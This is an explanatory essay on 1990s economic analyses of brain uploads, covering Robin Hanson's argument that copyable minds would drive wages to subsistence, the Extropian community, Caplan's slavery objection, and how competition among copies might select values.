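# Economic analyses of uploads and machine-intelligence growth in the 1990s

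## What is an upload, and who studied its economics in the 1990s?

An upload is a computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one yet. In the 1990s a small circle of writers, many of them programmers and researchers interested in the far future, asked how uploads would affect wages, population and economic growth. Robin Hanson, a physicist and AI researcher who retrained as an economist, wrote nearly all of the formal work. He concluded that wages could fall to the cost of keeping a worker running, that competition among copies could change what most people value, and that the world economy could grow ten times as fast as it does now, or faster.

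### Copying a brain without understanding it

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, described making an upload in two stages. Scientists first work out a rule for how each kind of small brain unit (synapses, single cells or clusters of cells) changes its internal state when its neighbours act on it. Engineers then take one real brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and run a model of them all on a computer. If the rules are good enough, the model should respond to sights and sounds much as the original person did. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, later described the steps as scanning, reconstruction and emulation, and suggested feeding thin slices of brain tissue into powerful microscopes as one way to scan the brain.

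Hanson compared uploading to porting software, which means moving a program to a new language or a new type of computer. A programmer who knows what each instruction does on the old machine can reproduce those instructions on the new one, and the program will run there even if the programmer doesn't understand how it works. In an upload, the brain's small units correspond to the instructions and the person corresponds to the program. Designing an AI is more like writing a new program from scratch, which requires understanding the whole program.

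The comparison depends entirely on modeling the small units well enough. Hanson thought that a good enough model must exist, because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local and because a working brain tolerates small disturbances, though he allowed that it might be hard to find. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that quantum gravity plays an important role in the brain, which would undermine this reasoning, but Hanson judged the idea extremely unlikely. He expected most early attempts to fail because they left out details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion, and the resulting minds to go mad or attempt suicide. He did not try to settle whether a successful upload would feel anything. It would act as if it did, which is enough for the economics because an employer pays for the work.

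Because an upload is software, it can be copied, backed up in case of accident, and run faster or slower than a biological brain, depending on the hardware. Copying matters most for the supply of labour, because a copy of a trained lawyer is a trained lawyer from the first moment, with no childhood or schooling to pay for. Hanson based his argument about falling wages on this. He supposed that a brain model needs 10^15 instructions per second and the same number of bits of fast memory. With the nanomechanical computers that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed, a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall could then carry a brain running some 260 times faster than ours, on about 16 watts.

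### Why copying might come first

In the 1994 article, Hanson supposes that designing intelligence from scratch will turn out to be one of the hardest tasks engineers ever face. Computers would then reach the raw power of a human brain well before anybody knew how to program them to think like a person. In the meantime, human labour would stay valuable even if computers did many particular tasks better, and most wealth would still consist of people's ability to work. The first uploads would therefore arrive when demand for their skills was strong. If loyal human-level AI came first, Hanson wrote, having it would be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, and there would be hardly any point in working. There would presumably also be little money in creating uploads.

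His evidence for the premise was thin. He said in a footnote that it was his impression from nine years of AI research and that many AI researchers disagreed. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had commented on a draft of the article, expected a different order of events. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) conceded that conventional AI had dealt with only about a millionth of the problem, but he thought that imitating nervous systems directly was also very slow, partly because examining working brains is so tedious. He favored robots that would gain abilities a few at a time, roughly as animals did in evolution. He expected them to reason like humans between 2030 and 2040, on computers performing 30 trillion instructions per second.

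That is about a thirtieth of the computing power that Hanson assumed, a small gap by the standards of such guesses. The real disagreement was over which knowledge would come first, how to build a mind or how to read one, and neither man had a measured rate of progress that could decide it. (Designed AI has so far gone much further.)

By 1998, Hanson's analysis no longer depended on uploads. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* covers any machine that can take over human jobs, and treats uploads as one possible route to such machines. In its model, computers gradually get cheaper and better, and machine intelligence is not invented on any particular date.

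### The Extropians and their journals

Hanson took a physics degree at the University of California at Irvine and two master's degrees, in physics and the philosophy of science, at the University of Chicago. According to his curriculum vitae, he worked on machine learning at Lockheed's AI centre from 1984 to 1989 and on Bayesian statistics at NASA's Ames Research Center until 1993, which are the nine years mentioned in the footnote. When his upload article, the best-known economic analysis of the subject, came out, he was a graduate student at Caltech, working as a research assistant on the design of institutions. Hanson explained on his home page that he had been inventing alternative institutions as a hobby and had gone back to school because he was not getting very far without contacts or credentials. He completed a doctorate in social science at Caltech, moved to Berkeley in 1997 on a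 health-policy fellowship, during which he wrote the growth models, and became an economics professor at George Mason University in 1999.

Hanson's readers were mostly Extropians. Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992; they coined the name as an opposite to entropy. The Observer (1995) described the group as a loose association of computer programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and libertarians. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) advertised coverage of machine intelligence, life extension, smart drugs, nanotechnology, electronic money and ways to abolish income tax. The magazine had published 17 printed issues by 1996. Reboil's *Extropy*, an online index, lists the engineer J. Storrs Hall, the digital-money pioneers Nick Szabo and Hal Finney, Moravec and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle among its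 more frequent authors. Hanson's article acknowledges all five, along with Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who had predicted a "singularity" brought on by greater-than-human intelligence. Hanson had been on the group's mailing list since 1991 but declined to sign on to "Extropianism" or any other "ism".

Subscribers to the mailing list gave new work some of the scrutiny it would get elsewhere from seminars and referees. On 30 September 1998 Hanson (1998) announced his growth model there under its first title, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. The next day a subscriber named Joe Jenkins asked why the model made slaves of sentient machines, and whether people would tolerate thousands of copies of themselves. Hanson (1998) answered that the results were the same whether or not machines owned themselves. He added that politics might well intervene, but the first step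 was to see what would happen if it did not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later his main opponent in the argument over how fast AI would take off, set aside "my personal objections" and pointed him to an essay on nanotechnology and international security. The discussion was good for a mailing list, but the audience was self-selected. Bostrom thought the best exchanges were in some respects far ahead of anything in print, but he also called the quality of postings varied, which was an understatement.

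In early 1998, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded a more formal outlet, the *Journal of Transhumanism*. It has since changed its name twice and is now the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies. According to that journal's *Journal History*, its purpose was to publish academic-quality research on subjects that many mainstream journals shun as too speculative, radical or interdisciplinary. The contents page of the Journal of Evolution and Technology (2003), as it was called after the first name change, lists one paper for each of the first five volumes. In October 1998, Hanson (1998) introduced himself to the Extropians as the new chief editor in *Seeking reviewers for J. of Transhumanism*, said the journal had published two articles so far, and asked for volunteer referees.

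None of this work appeared in economics journals, because people who described particular future machines seldom knew much economics, and economists who looked decades ahead preferred broad aggregates to specific inventions. Hanson did publish in professional journals on other topics, including a short correction in *Econometrica* in 1996 and a peer-reviewed paper on consensus in *Theory and Decision* in 1998. This suggests that the subject was the obstacle, although he may never have sent the upload and growth papers to an economics journal. He did not claim academic standing for them either. He listed the upload article in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, and in his curriculum vitae he marks none of his futurist papers of the 1990s as peer reviewed. The economics in them is still standard, and a reader can check it line by line.

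### The economics, in one small office

An office that reviews contracts, standing in for a whole trade, can illustrate most of that economics. The first lawyer takes the easiest and best-paid work, so each additional lawyer adds less than the one before.

| Lawyers | Output per day | Added by the last lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $180 | $80 |
| 3 | $240 | $60 |
| 4 | $280 | $40 |
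| 5 | $300 | $20 |

The right-hand column shows the *marginal product* of labour, which is the extra output from one more worker. Under competition, it sets everybody's pay. If the office has three equally good lawyers, each earns $60 a day. A lawyer can't hold out for more, because the office would lose only $60 a day if one left, and needn't accept less, because a rival firm would gain by offering more. Together the three lawyers earn $180 a day, and the owner keeps $60.

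Now the office buys search software that makes every lawyer half as productive again. The third lawyer adds $90 instead of $60, so pay rises to $90. The software is a *complement* to the lawyers because it makes their labour more valuable. Suppose the office instead installs two machines that can each do a lawyer's entire job. With five workers, the last adds $20, so pay falls to $20 for humans and machines alike. These machines are *substitutes* for the lawyers. Total output rises from $240 to $300, but the three humans now earn only $60 between them. The other $240, before the cost of the machines, goes to whoever owns the office and its machines. People who live on investments may therefore gain while people who live on wages lose. One machine can also have both effects, replacing the people in one job and making the labour of people in all the others more valuable.

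The *subsistence wage* is the lowest wage on which a worker can keep living and working. If a lawyer needs $50 a day for food and rent, a wage of $20 a day is below subsistence. An upload needs hardware, energy and upkeep instead, and if those cost $15 a day, it can get by on the $20 wage that is too low for the lawyer.

An economy's *doubling time* is how long it takes to double its output at its current growth rate, roughly 70 divided by the yearly percentage. Hanson used 4.3% a year as the familiar growth rate of the world economy, which gives a doubling time of about 16 years. Growth also depends on where better technology comes from. If the office's methods improve by 1% every year whatever the office does, growth is *exogenous*, meaning that the rate comes from outside the model. If the methods improve with every thousand contracts the lawyers handle, growth is *endogenous*, because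 a bigger office learns faster and that learning makes it grow further.

Hanson preferred to assume exogenous growth so that critics would not say he had rigged his result. When Doug Bailey, another subscriber to the Extropians list, suggested that an endogenous model might suit advanced AI better, Hanson (1998) replied that such models produce large changes in growth rates more easily and that economists agreed less on how to build them. Hanson thanked Bailey in the finished paper and included one endogenous variation, in which technology improves with production experience.

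The worry behind these models goes back at least to Ricardo, who wrote in the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1821) that he had changed his mind about machinery and now thought it could harm labourers. Hanson cites him along with John Maynard Keynes and Wassily Leontief, both of whom forecast that machines would eventually substitute for most human labour. He cites Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, for the standard view that machines would continue to complement workers indefinitely. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson expected substitution and welcomed it. His *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984) predicted that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil and argued that most people would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs. Beyond this dispute over complements and substitutes,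 Hanson found very little research on the long-run economic effects of machine intelligence.

### The main papers, by date

- **March 1994:** Hanson, *If Uploads Come First*, in *Extropy*, on wages, values and politics among copied minds.
- **May 1994:** Moravec, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, on robots that reach human ability step by step.
- **1995:** Hanson, *Lilliputian Uploads*, in *Extropy*, on uploads with bodies a few millimetres high.
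- **March 1998:** Moravec, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, in the *Journal of Transhumanism*.
- **June 1998:** Hanson (1998), *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, in the *Journal of Transhumanism*, on investment and explosive growth.
- **September 1998:** Hanson, *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, on his website, on the growth record since prehistory.
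- **September to October 1998:** Hanson, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, on his website, on growth and wages when machines can do human jobs.
- **October 1998:** *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a symposium in *Extropy* with Hanson as editor.
- **December 1999:** Anders Sandberg, *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, in the *Journal of Transhumanism*, on the physics of enormous computers.

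## Why would minds that can be copied push wages down to subsistence?

In the contract office, two machines that could do a lawyer's whole job were enough to lower everyone's pay. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson asked how far wages would fall if factories could produce trained lawyers as quickly as they build computers. He recalled in a 2006 debate with the bioethicist James Hughes that he wrote the article over the Christmas break of 1993, halfway through his first year of graduate economics. It uses roughly the theory that a first-year graduate student would know.

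### The lawyer and the loan

Hanson's argument begins with an upload who practises contract law and doesn't care whether the world has more people like her. Someone offers to pay to copy her. The original would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson supposed she would agree if she expected the copy's life to be worth living. For that, the copy's wages, plus interest on any initial savings, would have to cover some minimum standard of living.

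If wages are well above that minimum, a copy can borrow the price of its brain and body, repay the loan from its earnings, and still be glad to exist. The lender might be the original, or an investor who shares the risk instead of asking for fixed payments. The original also has to weigh the pleasure of company against the extra competition for work. These considerations determine the lowest expected income at which she will still agree to be copied, and unless somebody stops her, she will keep agreeing until wages fall to that level.

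In an invented example, a trade has 1,000 lawyers who each earn $100,000 a year. A copy costs $30,000 a year, of which $20,000 is its loan payment and $10,000 covers energy, upkeep and space. The fall in pay follows from a standard formula in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a much later treatment of the same worry. Output is A × L^a × K^b, where L is the number of workers, K is the capital they work with and A is the level of technology. The wage is the marginal product of labour, a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. If a and b are both one half and the capital stays fixed, quadrupling the number of lawyers halves their pay.

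| Lawyers | Yearly wage | Left for a copy after loan payment and living costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| 4,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| 6,250 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| 11,111 | $30,000 | $0 |

An upload called Ann wants $20,000 a year for comforts, so she stops agreeing to copies when there are 4,000 lawyers. Beth, who is equally good at the work, finds life worth living with no money left over, so she keeps agreeing to copies. Eventually there are 11,111 lawyers, eleven times as many as before, and most are copies of Beth. By then the wage has fallen below the $40,000 a year that a human needs for food and rent, and Ann's copies have to accept the same wage as Beth's or leave the trade.

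More capital raises the wage only temporarily. If the trade's offices and software quadruple, pay doubles to $60,000, but copying then resumes until there are about 44,000 lawyers and pay is back to $30,000. An economy is *Malthusian*, after Thomas Malthus, who described the process in 1798, when population grows at least as fast as output, so that income per head stays at or falls towards subsistence. For the last few centuries, human output has grown faster than the human population. Uploads, however, could multiply as fast as factories could build their brains and bodies, provided that somebody paid the factories. Cheaper hardware lowers the wage further. In the example, halving the loan payment reduces the wage at which copying stops from $30,000 to $20,000.

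### Why a few willing uploads are enough

Hanson accepted that few of the people who would make productive uploads would work for subsistence wages. In an ordinary labour market their refusal would settle the matter, because an employer who loses 99 candidates out of 100 has only one worker left. With copying, that one worker can fill every post. The wage therefore depends on the least demanding capable upload and hardly at all on the typical one. (Beth's outlook on life also becomes very common, which raises separate questions about values.)

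A footnote adds the condition that there must be too many willing uploads for them to conspire to keep their wages high. If Beth's family had the whole trade to itself and acted as one, it would earn most by stopping at about 2,800 copies, at a wage of $60,000, twice what a copy costs. Hanson expected some families to centralise their decisions about copying in this way, and to sell their labour above cost to recover what they had spent on training, much as software firms do. But any rival family can undercut them. A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias later pointed out that a single member can also end the family's advantage by allowing copies on cheaper terms. That member may do well, but the member's own copies would again earn only about what they cost.

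Hanson listed several other things that would slow the fall in wages. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so janitors should keep their jobs longer than programmers. Large families of copies would think alike, which would be a handicap in creative trades, though contract law clients might prefer a standard product with a known reputation. People learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, so uploads would gain little from thinking much faster while most of their colleagues were human. In trades where no upload was trained, someone would have to finance the learning as well as the hardware.

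All of these would only delay the fall in wages. Hanson wrote that wages should fall "quickly" but gave no estimate in years. That is a serious gap for the people affected, because a fifty-year-old lawyer could reach retirement before a twenty-year decline ended, but a two-year decline would ruin her unless she had savings.

### The book-length version

Hanson (2016) returned to the scenario in *The Age of Em*, drawing on physics, sociology and much more economics, and now called uploads "ems", short for emulations. He expected that once 1,000 willing scanned humans compete for jobs, and engineers have found 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds, almost all wages would lie within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities.

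In a 2016 blog review titled *The Age of Em*, Bayesian Investor asked whether wages would be 50% or 1% above subsistence. An em could spend a third of its income as it liked at 50%, but would have almost nothing to spare for a bad month at 1%. In the *Introduction* to the book under review, Hanson described most ems as barely able to afford existence while working hard for at least half their waking hours, which suggests wages near the lower figure.

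Pay would also become much more equal. In a passage the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson wrote that the most gifted em can be as plentiful as any other, so talent would earn no premium and wages would differ mainly to cover the cost of training. Firms that now hire few lawyers because lawyers are expensive would hire more of them, and fewer janitors. Hanson also expected wages to make up a larger share of world income, because there would be so many more workers, even though each would earn very little.

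Copying also changes what a working life is like. In a talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) described a plumber who splits into a thousand copies each morning. Each copy does one two-hour job, and then all but one of them end. The survivor remembers a leisurely life with two hours of work a day, although work takes up more than 99% of the waking hours that he and his copies live through. An em can also get by on less money by running more slowly. In *Book Review*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander worked out a case in which a year at normal speed costs $100. An em with $10 in a bond paying 1% could run at a thousandth of that speed forever, and would experience about one week every twenty years.

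Alexander accepted most of what Hanson said would follow from cheap ems, but he doubted that ems would come before designed AI and thought Hanson had underestimated what employers would do to them. Employers could give ems a permanent dose of a simulated stimulant, or take control of the brain's reward centres, until the ems could think about nothing but work. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that such workers would lose out to more normal ones, because breaks make people more productive, wandering attention finds hidden problems, and friendships help people work together. This is good evidence about present-day workers, but weaker evidence about minds that employers could edit, test and restore from a backup thousands of times.

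### Would the workers be slaves?

Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, attacked the book's account of labour more directly in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. He asked why firms would copy anybody except humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and why they wouldn't use pain to motivate them. When Hanson pressed him, Caplan replied that neither most people nor the law would regard ems as human. Humans would at first control which brains to copy and the conditions in which the copies woke up. Employers could learn exactly what an em could do by giving a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, and could then demand the same from the rest. Ems chosen for docility would be unlikely to rebel. He concluded that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves, but this did not alarm him because he doubted that they would be conscious.

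Caplan and Hanson also disagreed about how much of the book would be wrong if Caplan was right. Caplan first estimated that at least 90% of its details would be wrong. Hanson writes in *Caplan Debate Status* that Caplan then checked five random pages and reported that they were "only 80% wrong". Hanson checked the same details and put the figure at 63%.

Hanson gave several reasons to doubt that ems would be enslaved. The first scans would destroy the brain, so firms would need volunteers, and successful people at the peak of their careers would not volunteer for slavery. *The Future of Slavery* also briefly surveys the economics of slavery. Owners relied on close control and pain mainly for simple physical work such as rowing or picking cotton, and tended to give slaves more freedom and a share of their earnings when a job needed judgement or goodwill. Hanson expected most em jobs to be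 complex, and in those jobs an investor would gain about as much from a debt the em had to repay as from owning the em.

Robin Hanson put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South. The actual share in the slave states in 1860 was about a third, and Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some of the survey's statements were wrong. The wage argument gives a better reason to expect little profit from enslaving copied minds. An owner can take only the difference between what a worker produces and what it costs to keep the worker running. Once copying has driven wages down to that cost, the difference is close to zero, and the owner would have to pay for guards and punishments out of it.

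Even if Caplan is right, the price of a lawyer's work still falls to the cost of running an uploaded lawyer. But in his account the upload doesn't decide whether a copy's life would be worth living, so nothing in the argument ensures that it will be. His objection therefore weakens Hanson's picture of contented workers much more than the forecast about wages.

### Who would own the capital?

In the invented trade, yearly output rises from $200 million to about $667 million. Under the formula, half of that goes to the lawyers and half to the owners of the offices, software and other capital, whose income rises from $100 million to $333 million. Suppose the 1,000 original lawyers owned all this capital in equal shares. Each used to receive $100,000 in wages and $100,000 from capital, and can now stop working and collect $333,000. Hanson made the same point in 1994 when he wrote that it was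 possible to make almost everyone better off. If people held similar mixtures of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, they would gain more from their capital than they lost in wages.

A lawyer with only a tenth of an equal share would see her income fall from $110,000 to $33,000 if she stopped working, which is less than she needs to live on. To break even, she would need a little over two-fifths of an equal share. The result depends heavily on initial ownership, which Hanson did not model. Part of the gain also depends on uploads repaying their loans. He suggested that investors might lend to a whole family of copies, or refuse any upload whose copies had deliberately defaulted, and he noted that the law would have to permit this.

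Hughes called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). In the debate that followed, he said that he owned shares in mutual funds and still felt that unaccountable elites were deciding his future. He wanted a guaranteed basic income instead of reliance on share ownership. Hanson protested that he had been making a forecast, had never opposed redistribution, and had described a scenario consistent with either high or low concentration of ownership. That is a fair defence, but it means that the article doesn't establish whether most people would end up rich or destitute.

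Caplan thought it odd for Hanson to call humans "marginalized" in a world where they had originally owned everything. He argued that people who hold most of the shares are in charge whether or not they work. But humans would have to keep those shares. Hanson hoped they would be treated like today's retirees, whom nobody robs, partly because robbing them would threaten the laws that protect everyone else. Caplan replied that ems live through millennia in one human year, so even a 0.5% chance of expropriation in each em generation adds up to about a 40% chance per human year.

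His figure implies roughly a hundred generations a year. If ems ran at a thousand times human speed and a generation lasted 25 years, there would be forty generations a year, and the risk would be about 18%. The 0.5% is a guess, but the reasoning is sound as long as each generation faces the danger anew. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answered only that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee.

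### Hanson's advice

Hanson advised individuals to own things other than their ability to work: mutual funds, real estate and, if the law allowed it, assets bought by selling a fraction of their future wages. He advised anyone who couldn't diversify to save more. This is sensible for people with money to spare, but in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* Hanson later acknowledged that most people own little besides their ability to earn, and proposed a cheaper method. A fund would split each of its assets into two claims, one that pays out if machines suddenly take most jobs by a certain date and one that pays out if they don't. Workers would buy the first kind and investors the second.

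Hanson calculated that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. That covers only one year's pay, and covering a whole career's would cost many times more unless the assets rose steeply in value after the event, as he expects. He also admitted that he had not persuaded any worried acquaintances to act on the idea.

He advised governments to tax uploads and their copies rather than forbid them, and to give the proceeds to the people who would otherwise lose. In the invented trade, a tax of $5,000 on each copy raises the wage at which copying stops to $35,000, which leaves about 8,200 lawyers. Output is then $571 million, less than without the tax but far more than the original $200 million. The tax brings in about $41 million, or $41,000 for each of the 1,000 original lawyers, just enough to live on.

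Hanson remarked that such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, if one counts each copy separately. In this example the remaining copies lose nothing, because their wage rises by the full amount of the tax. The losers are the owners of other capital and the copies that are never made. Hanson and Hughes disagreed about whether those unmade copies count morally. Hughes held that only existing people have rights and was willing to limit copying by law. Hanson thought that creating a life worth living is good, so preventing vast numbers of such lives is a real loss.

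They did agree that enforcement would be difficult. Hanson imagined an upload whose hardware costs $1 a year in a country with a legal minimum wage of $100 a year. A business with 10,000 employees would cost its owner $1 million a year if he obeyed the law, but only $10,000 plus the expense of hiding some computers if he staffed it with secret copies of himself. None of the copies would complain. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every suitable computer, and no country could be allowed to opt out, so the rule would need global government. A tax would also tempt owners to hide copies, but a small tax would tempt them much less than a minimum wage of a hundred times the hardware cost.

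Hanson also advised integrating uploads into ordinary society and not delaying them. He observed that short people don't rise up and kill tall people, partly because some of their best friends are tall, whereas segregated groups and slaves have often rebelled. Uploads should therefore live, work, lend and trade under the same institutions as everyone else. The comparison is less reassuring if one population thinks a thousand times faster than the other, since friendships between them would be hard to maintain.

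He argued against delay because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. The first few dozen uploads could then run fast and copy themselves into nearly every job before others had a chance, making the change more sudden and more dangerous. In 2016 he still recommended speeding up research on models of brain cells, because if those models came last, the transition would arrive without warning. He did not mention that delay would also give people who own nothing but their labour more years to buy the assets he was telling them to hold.

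## What values would survive competition among copies?

In the hypothetical trade of contract lawyers, Beth agrees to copies that Ann refuses, so Beth's outlook becomes common even though nobody changes their mind. Hanson expected the same selection across the whole economy, for every desire or moral conviction that affects how readily a mind makes copies and how well those copies do. He wrote that copying would make Darwinian evolution a powerful force in human history again.

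### Why human values now change slowly

Natural selection changes values when people differ in what they want, pass those wants on to their descendants, and have more or fewer descendants because of them. Hanson thought humans meet these conditions, so over enough generations their values should come to favour the largest population that technology can support. Today's small families would then be temporary, the result of surroundings changing faster than inherited tastes. People also pick up ideas from friends and teachers, but he argued that they inherit their openness to outside ideas, through genes or upbringing, and that selection can reduce it.

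Selection takes time, and the few centuries of rising incomes cover only about a dozen generations. Hanson expected that the economy would soon grow faster than humans can have babies, and he concluded that the world was changing too fast for selection to catch up.

The human process may be faster than that. Hanson mentioned the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century. If one person in a million belonged to such a group, all other couples had two children, and nobody joined or left, the group would make up half the population after about nine generations, or 250 years. Real groups lose members and their birth rates fall, so this is close to an upper limit. Even so, in *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson later judged it likely that today's civilisation will fall and be replaced by societies like those descended from the Amish and the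 Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews).

### What copying would change

Copying lets uploads reproduce without the long delay between human generations. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) thought that a population of uploads might double in days or less. A copy also starts with all of the original's values, whereas a child gets a mixture from two parents and the surrounding culture.

Lenders would speed up selection further, because they could refuse loans to the unfit rather than wait for them to fail, as happens in natural selection. To get their money back, they would look for capable people whose values are both extreme and pliable. Investors could also start several copies from the same saved state, drug or even torture each one differently, and keep whichever works best. Hanson did not advocate this, but he expected somebody to do it if it was effective. He suspected that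 ordinary people already differ enough to make it unnecessary.

Over many rounds of copying, he expected selection to favour values that bring a lineage (an upload and all its copies) the highest long-run financial return. Uploads reluctant to copy themselves would own a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Those who copy themselves for the love of it would become numerous for a while, but then lose out in both wealth and numbers. The winners would therefore not be as poor as possible, but they would give up "frills", meaning consumption that doesn't contribute its share to long-run productivity. For example, if one evening off improves the next day's work but a second doesn't, the second is a frill.

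Attitudes to death would change too. An upload might be able to fund a copy for a venture that would probably fail, and if it did, the copy would run out of money and lose its brain and body. Many people would refuse because they regard this as dying. Others would think it not much worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, and Hanson expected their attitude to spread.

A hypothetical case shows the limits of this boldness. Each of the 1,000 copies in a family enters a venture with a 10% chance of earning enough to run 20 copies and a 90% chance of ending that copy. If the ventures succeed or fail independently, the family grows to about 2,000. If they all depend on the same court ruling, the family has a 90% chance of disappearing. Selection therefore favours minds that accept independent risks but avoid shared ones. Hanson wrote in a footnote that selected values should be roughly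 neutral towards risk over the long run, but roughly logarithmic in the returns from any short period. On a logarithmic scale, halving one's wealth is as bad as doubling it is good. That suits a lineage that stakes everything again each year, because a doubling and a halving together leave it where it started.

He thought the wish for children would be the hardest value to change. Early uploading technology probably couldn't create a baby's brain or model how one develops. Even when it could, children would be a poor investment, because adult copies could offer new perspectives more cheaply. Competition to reproduce would therefore work against the wish for children, which has kept humans reproducing.

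### The result from Hansson and Stuart

Hanson took the link between population and values from *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990), in which the economists Hansson and Stuart modelled an economy where population depends on people's choices. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximize biological fitness given the available resources, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain. People also follow the "golden rule" of saving, acting as if the welfare of every future generation counted as much as their own.

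An example illustrates the golden rule. Suppose a family's output per head is the square root of its capital per head, and a tenth of the capital wears out each year. If the family always saves a quarter of its output, it ends up producing 2.5 units per head and consuming about 1.9. If it saves half, it produces 5 and consumes 2.5. If it saves three-quarters, it produces 7.5 but consumes only about 1.9. Saving half therefore allows the most consumption in every later generation, and if consumption helps children survive, a family that saves half leaves the most descendants.

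Collins (2011) pointed out in *Consumption and fitness* that the result holds only if consumption goes along with reproductive success and savings are safe from theft. People in rich countries mostly don't turn extra consumption into extra children, and Collins (2013) added in *Natural selection and saving* that developed Western countries save well below the golden-rule level. Humans are therefore poor evidence for the theory. Uploads fit the first assumption much better, because money buys copies directly, but their savings are no safer from theft than anyone else's.

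Copies should also be more patient than parents. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, the anthropologist Rogers calculated that selection on humans should produce a long-term interest rate of about 2% a year, or a factor of two per generation. A child carries only half of a parent's genes, so selection favors a sacrifice for the child only if it brings twice the benefit. An upload's copy carries everything, so this reason for impatience disappears. In *Evolved Preferences*, posted to the Extropians list, Hanson (1997) credited the factor of two to Hansson and Stuart, but he drew the right conclusion from it. He expected a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (Bayesians revise their beliefs by the rules of probability) and noted that science fiction instead favors impatient young men who take risks.

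### A race between the stars

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applied the same reasoning to space. In his model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis" such as a star, grows into a colony, and launches more seeds. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis, because it is hard to see how anybody could enforce a claim to an empty star against probes moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. The number of seeds that a colony delivers to the next stop is

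G = R / (C × A),

where R is the colony's resources when it launches, after paying for the launcher, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the flight. At the very front of the wave, the winning strategy is the one with the highest average speed among those that keep G at 1 or more.

Suppose a colony grows for 100 years and then sends 2,000 seeds on a 100-year flight to stars 10 light-years away. If one in a thousand survives, two arrive, and the colonists advance at 5% of the speed of light. A rival colony launches after 80 years, when it can build only 1,000 seeds. One still arrives, and the rival's descendants advance at about 5.6% of the speed of light. The first colony has more descendants, but they reach each new star after the rival's have taken it. Eventually the frontier contains only colonists who have given up all their surplus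 to spread faster.

Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fell behind would keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry after the frontier, so few would stay to build anything lasting. He suggested that such a wave might have passed our region long ago, which would explain why astronomers see so many unused resources and no neighbours. Wei Dai, a subscriber to the Extropians list, asked whether the pressure to hurry would apply only at the borders between regions. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said somebody would need to work out a model.

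The argument requires many generations of colonists, a condition Hanson (2008) listed in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* along with enough variety among colonists and enough stability in their personalities between generations. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. *Space races* instead describes settlement by probes that travel so far in one flight that there are few generations, and so much less opportunity for selection.

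### Moravec's games and Bostrom's empty society

In Hanson's models, competition determines which minds survive. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) describes how competition might also replace the parts of a single mind. Moravec imagined humans and AIs living in a computer network and working to pay for memory and processing time. A human mind would need a simulated body and familiar surroundings, and he compared it to someone in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To cut costs, it would drop the simulated body. It would then buy replacements for its inner mental processes from the AIs, one at a time, with each purchase seeming sensible, until it was no longer human.

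Moravec welcomed this. In a later essay, which Hanson recommended to the Extropians in 2000, Moravec compared history to "a kind of cosmic Olympic games" in which survivors have to change in directions they do not choose. He thought the result would be the same whether machines went on alone or with uploaded humans, so people should embrace the change. This assumes that competition leads to the same place from any starting point. Hanson's 1994 argument gives a reason to doubt this, because the dominant uploads would have the values of a few unusual people at the beginning, and the outcome would depend on who those people were.

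Bostrom accepted much of the mechanism but did not welcome the outcome. If a plague killed every mammal, he wrote, the germs would have proved fitter, but that would not make the outcome good. In one of his scenarios, uploads learn to exchange parts of their minds. An upload buys arithmetic from a specialist firm, then language, then decisions about its personal life. Those who prefer to do such things themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans, and over time they lose to more efficient rivals. The economy might end up immensely rich and full of intelligent, intricate systems, but with none of them conscious, nobody would enjoy the wealth. Bostrom allowed that the parts of a mind may work well only with each other, in which case minds like ours would survive, but he saw no compelling reason to be confident of this.

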